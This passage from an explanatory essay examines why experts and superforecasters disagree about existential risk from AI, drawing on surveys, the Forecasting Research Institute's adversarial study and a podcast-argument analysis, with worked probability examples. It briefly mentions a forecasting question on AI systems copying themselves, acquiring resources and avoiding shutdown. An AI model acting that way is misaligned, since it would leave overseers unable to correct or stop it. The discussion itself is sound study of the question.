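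Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about the danger. Similarly, people who can define transubstantiation are more likely than others to be Catholics, but nobody takes this as evidence for the doctrine. Field's correlations were also weak (−0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated), and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

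Field also ran a small experiment in which each person read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about dangerous technology, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and only 87 people reached that stage. Five minutes of reading is unlikely to change an expert's mind, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of longer study.

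In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned participants were all experts on AI or related risks, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They spent weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in 2024, reports that neither group moved far towards the other. At the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 percent.

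Smaller disagreements, compounded over several steps, could produce those figures. If each group had reached its answer through six equally likely steps, the concerned group would have given each step about 76 percent and the sceptics about 33 percent. The groups were much closer in their views of the distant future. Asked how likely AI was to do humanity severe harm within a thousand years, including extinction, a great fall in population or widespread misery, the concerned group gave a median answer of 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent.

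The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

The institute's more recent surveys show less disagreement about when AI will match people. In April and May 2026, the median expert on its panel gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute said recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These forecasts bear on the premise about ability, but people who agree about the date can still disagree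 about what happens next.

Koçak and colleagues looked for the points on which podcast guests disagree. They paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about human extinction, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. In 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other. Language models then identified the root disagreements, which are those that don't depend on any other disagreement.

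| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6 percent | 40.1 percent |
| Forecasts | 10.7 percent | 25.7 percent |
| Present facts | 38.6 percent | 19.0 percent |
| Values | 16.6 percent | 11.1 percent |

The remaining disagreements are about definitions. The pessimists mostly argued that a system's goals and abilities could emerge in ways its makers don't foresee. The optimists answered that AI will improve gradually and that people design it, so it needn't have the drives that evolution gave to animals. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments that the models extracted, but this review didn't cover how the models classified the disagreements.

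If Koçak and colleagues are right, discussion changes so few minds because people disagree about what a machine that doesn't exist yet will do. They can't look up the answer, as they could for a present fact, and no tool can check it the way Lean checks a proof.

As with the two priors for Ruth's street, people can respond correctly to the same evidence and still end up far apart. Suppose both groups in the 2023 study saw something eight times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The concerned group should go from 20 percent to about 67 percent, and the sceptics from 0.12 percent to about 1 percent. The gap between them would grow from about 20 percentage points to about 66. To bring the sceptics to even odds, the evidence would have to be more than 800 times as likely if catastrophe is coming.

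So persistent disagreement shows that no argument known so far compels everyone who understands it. It doesn't show that either side is ignoring evidence, or that the arguments are worthless. Swoboda and colleagues also conclude from the wide disagreement between Hinton and LeCun that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. This should worry anyone who feels sure, because the people who turn out to be wrong will have felt sure too.

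There is more than one way to compromise between the estimates of 20 percent and 0.12 percent. The ordinary average is about 10 percent. Many forecasters prefer to multiply the odds together and take the square root, which gives about 1.7 percent. A person who can't judge the premises may have nothing better to go on than an average, but he should know that the choice of method changes his answer by a factor of about six.
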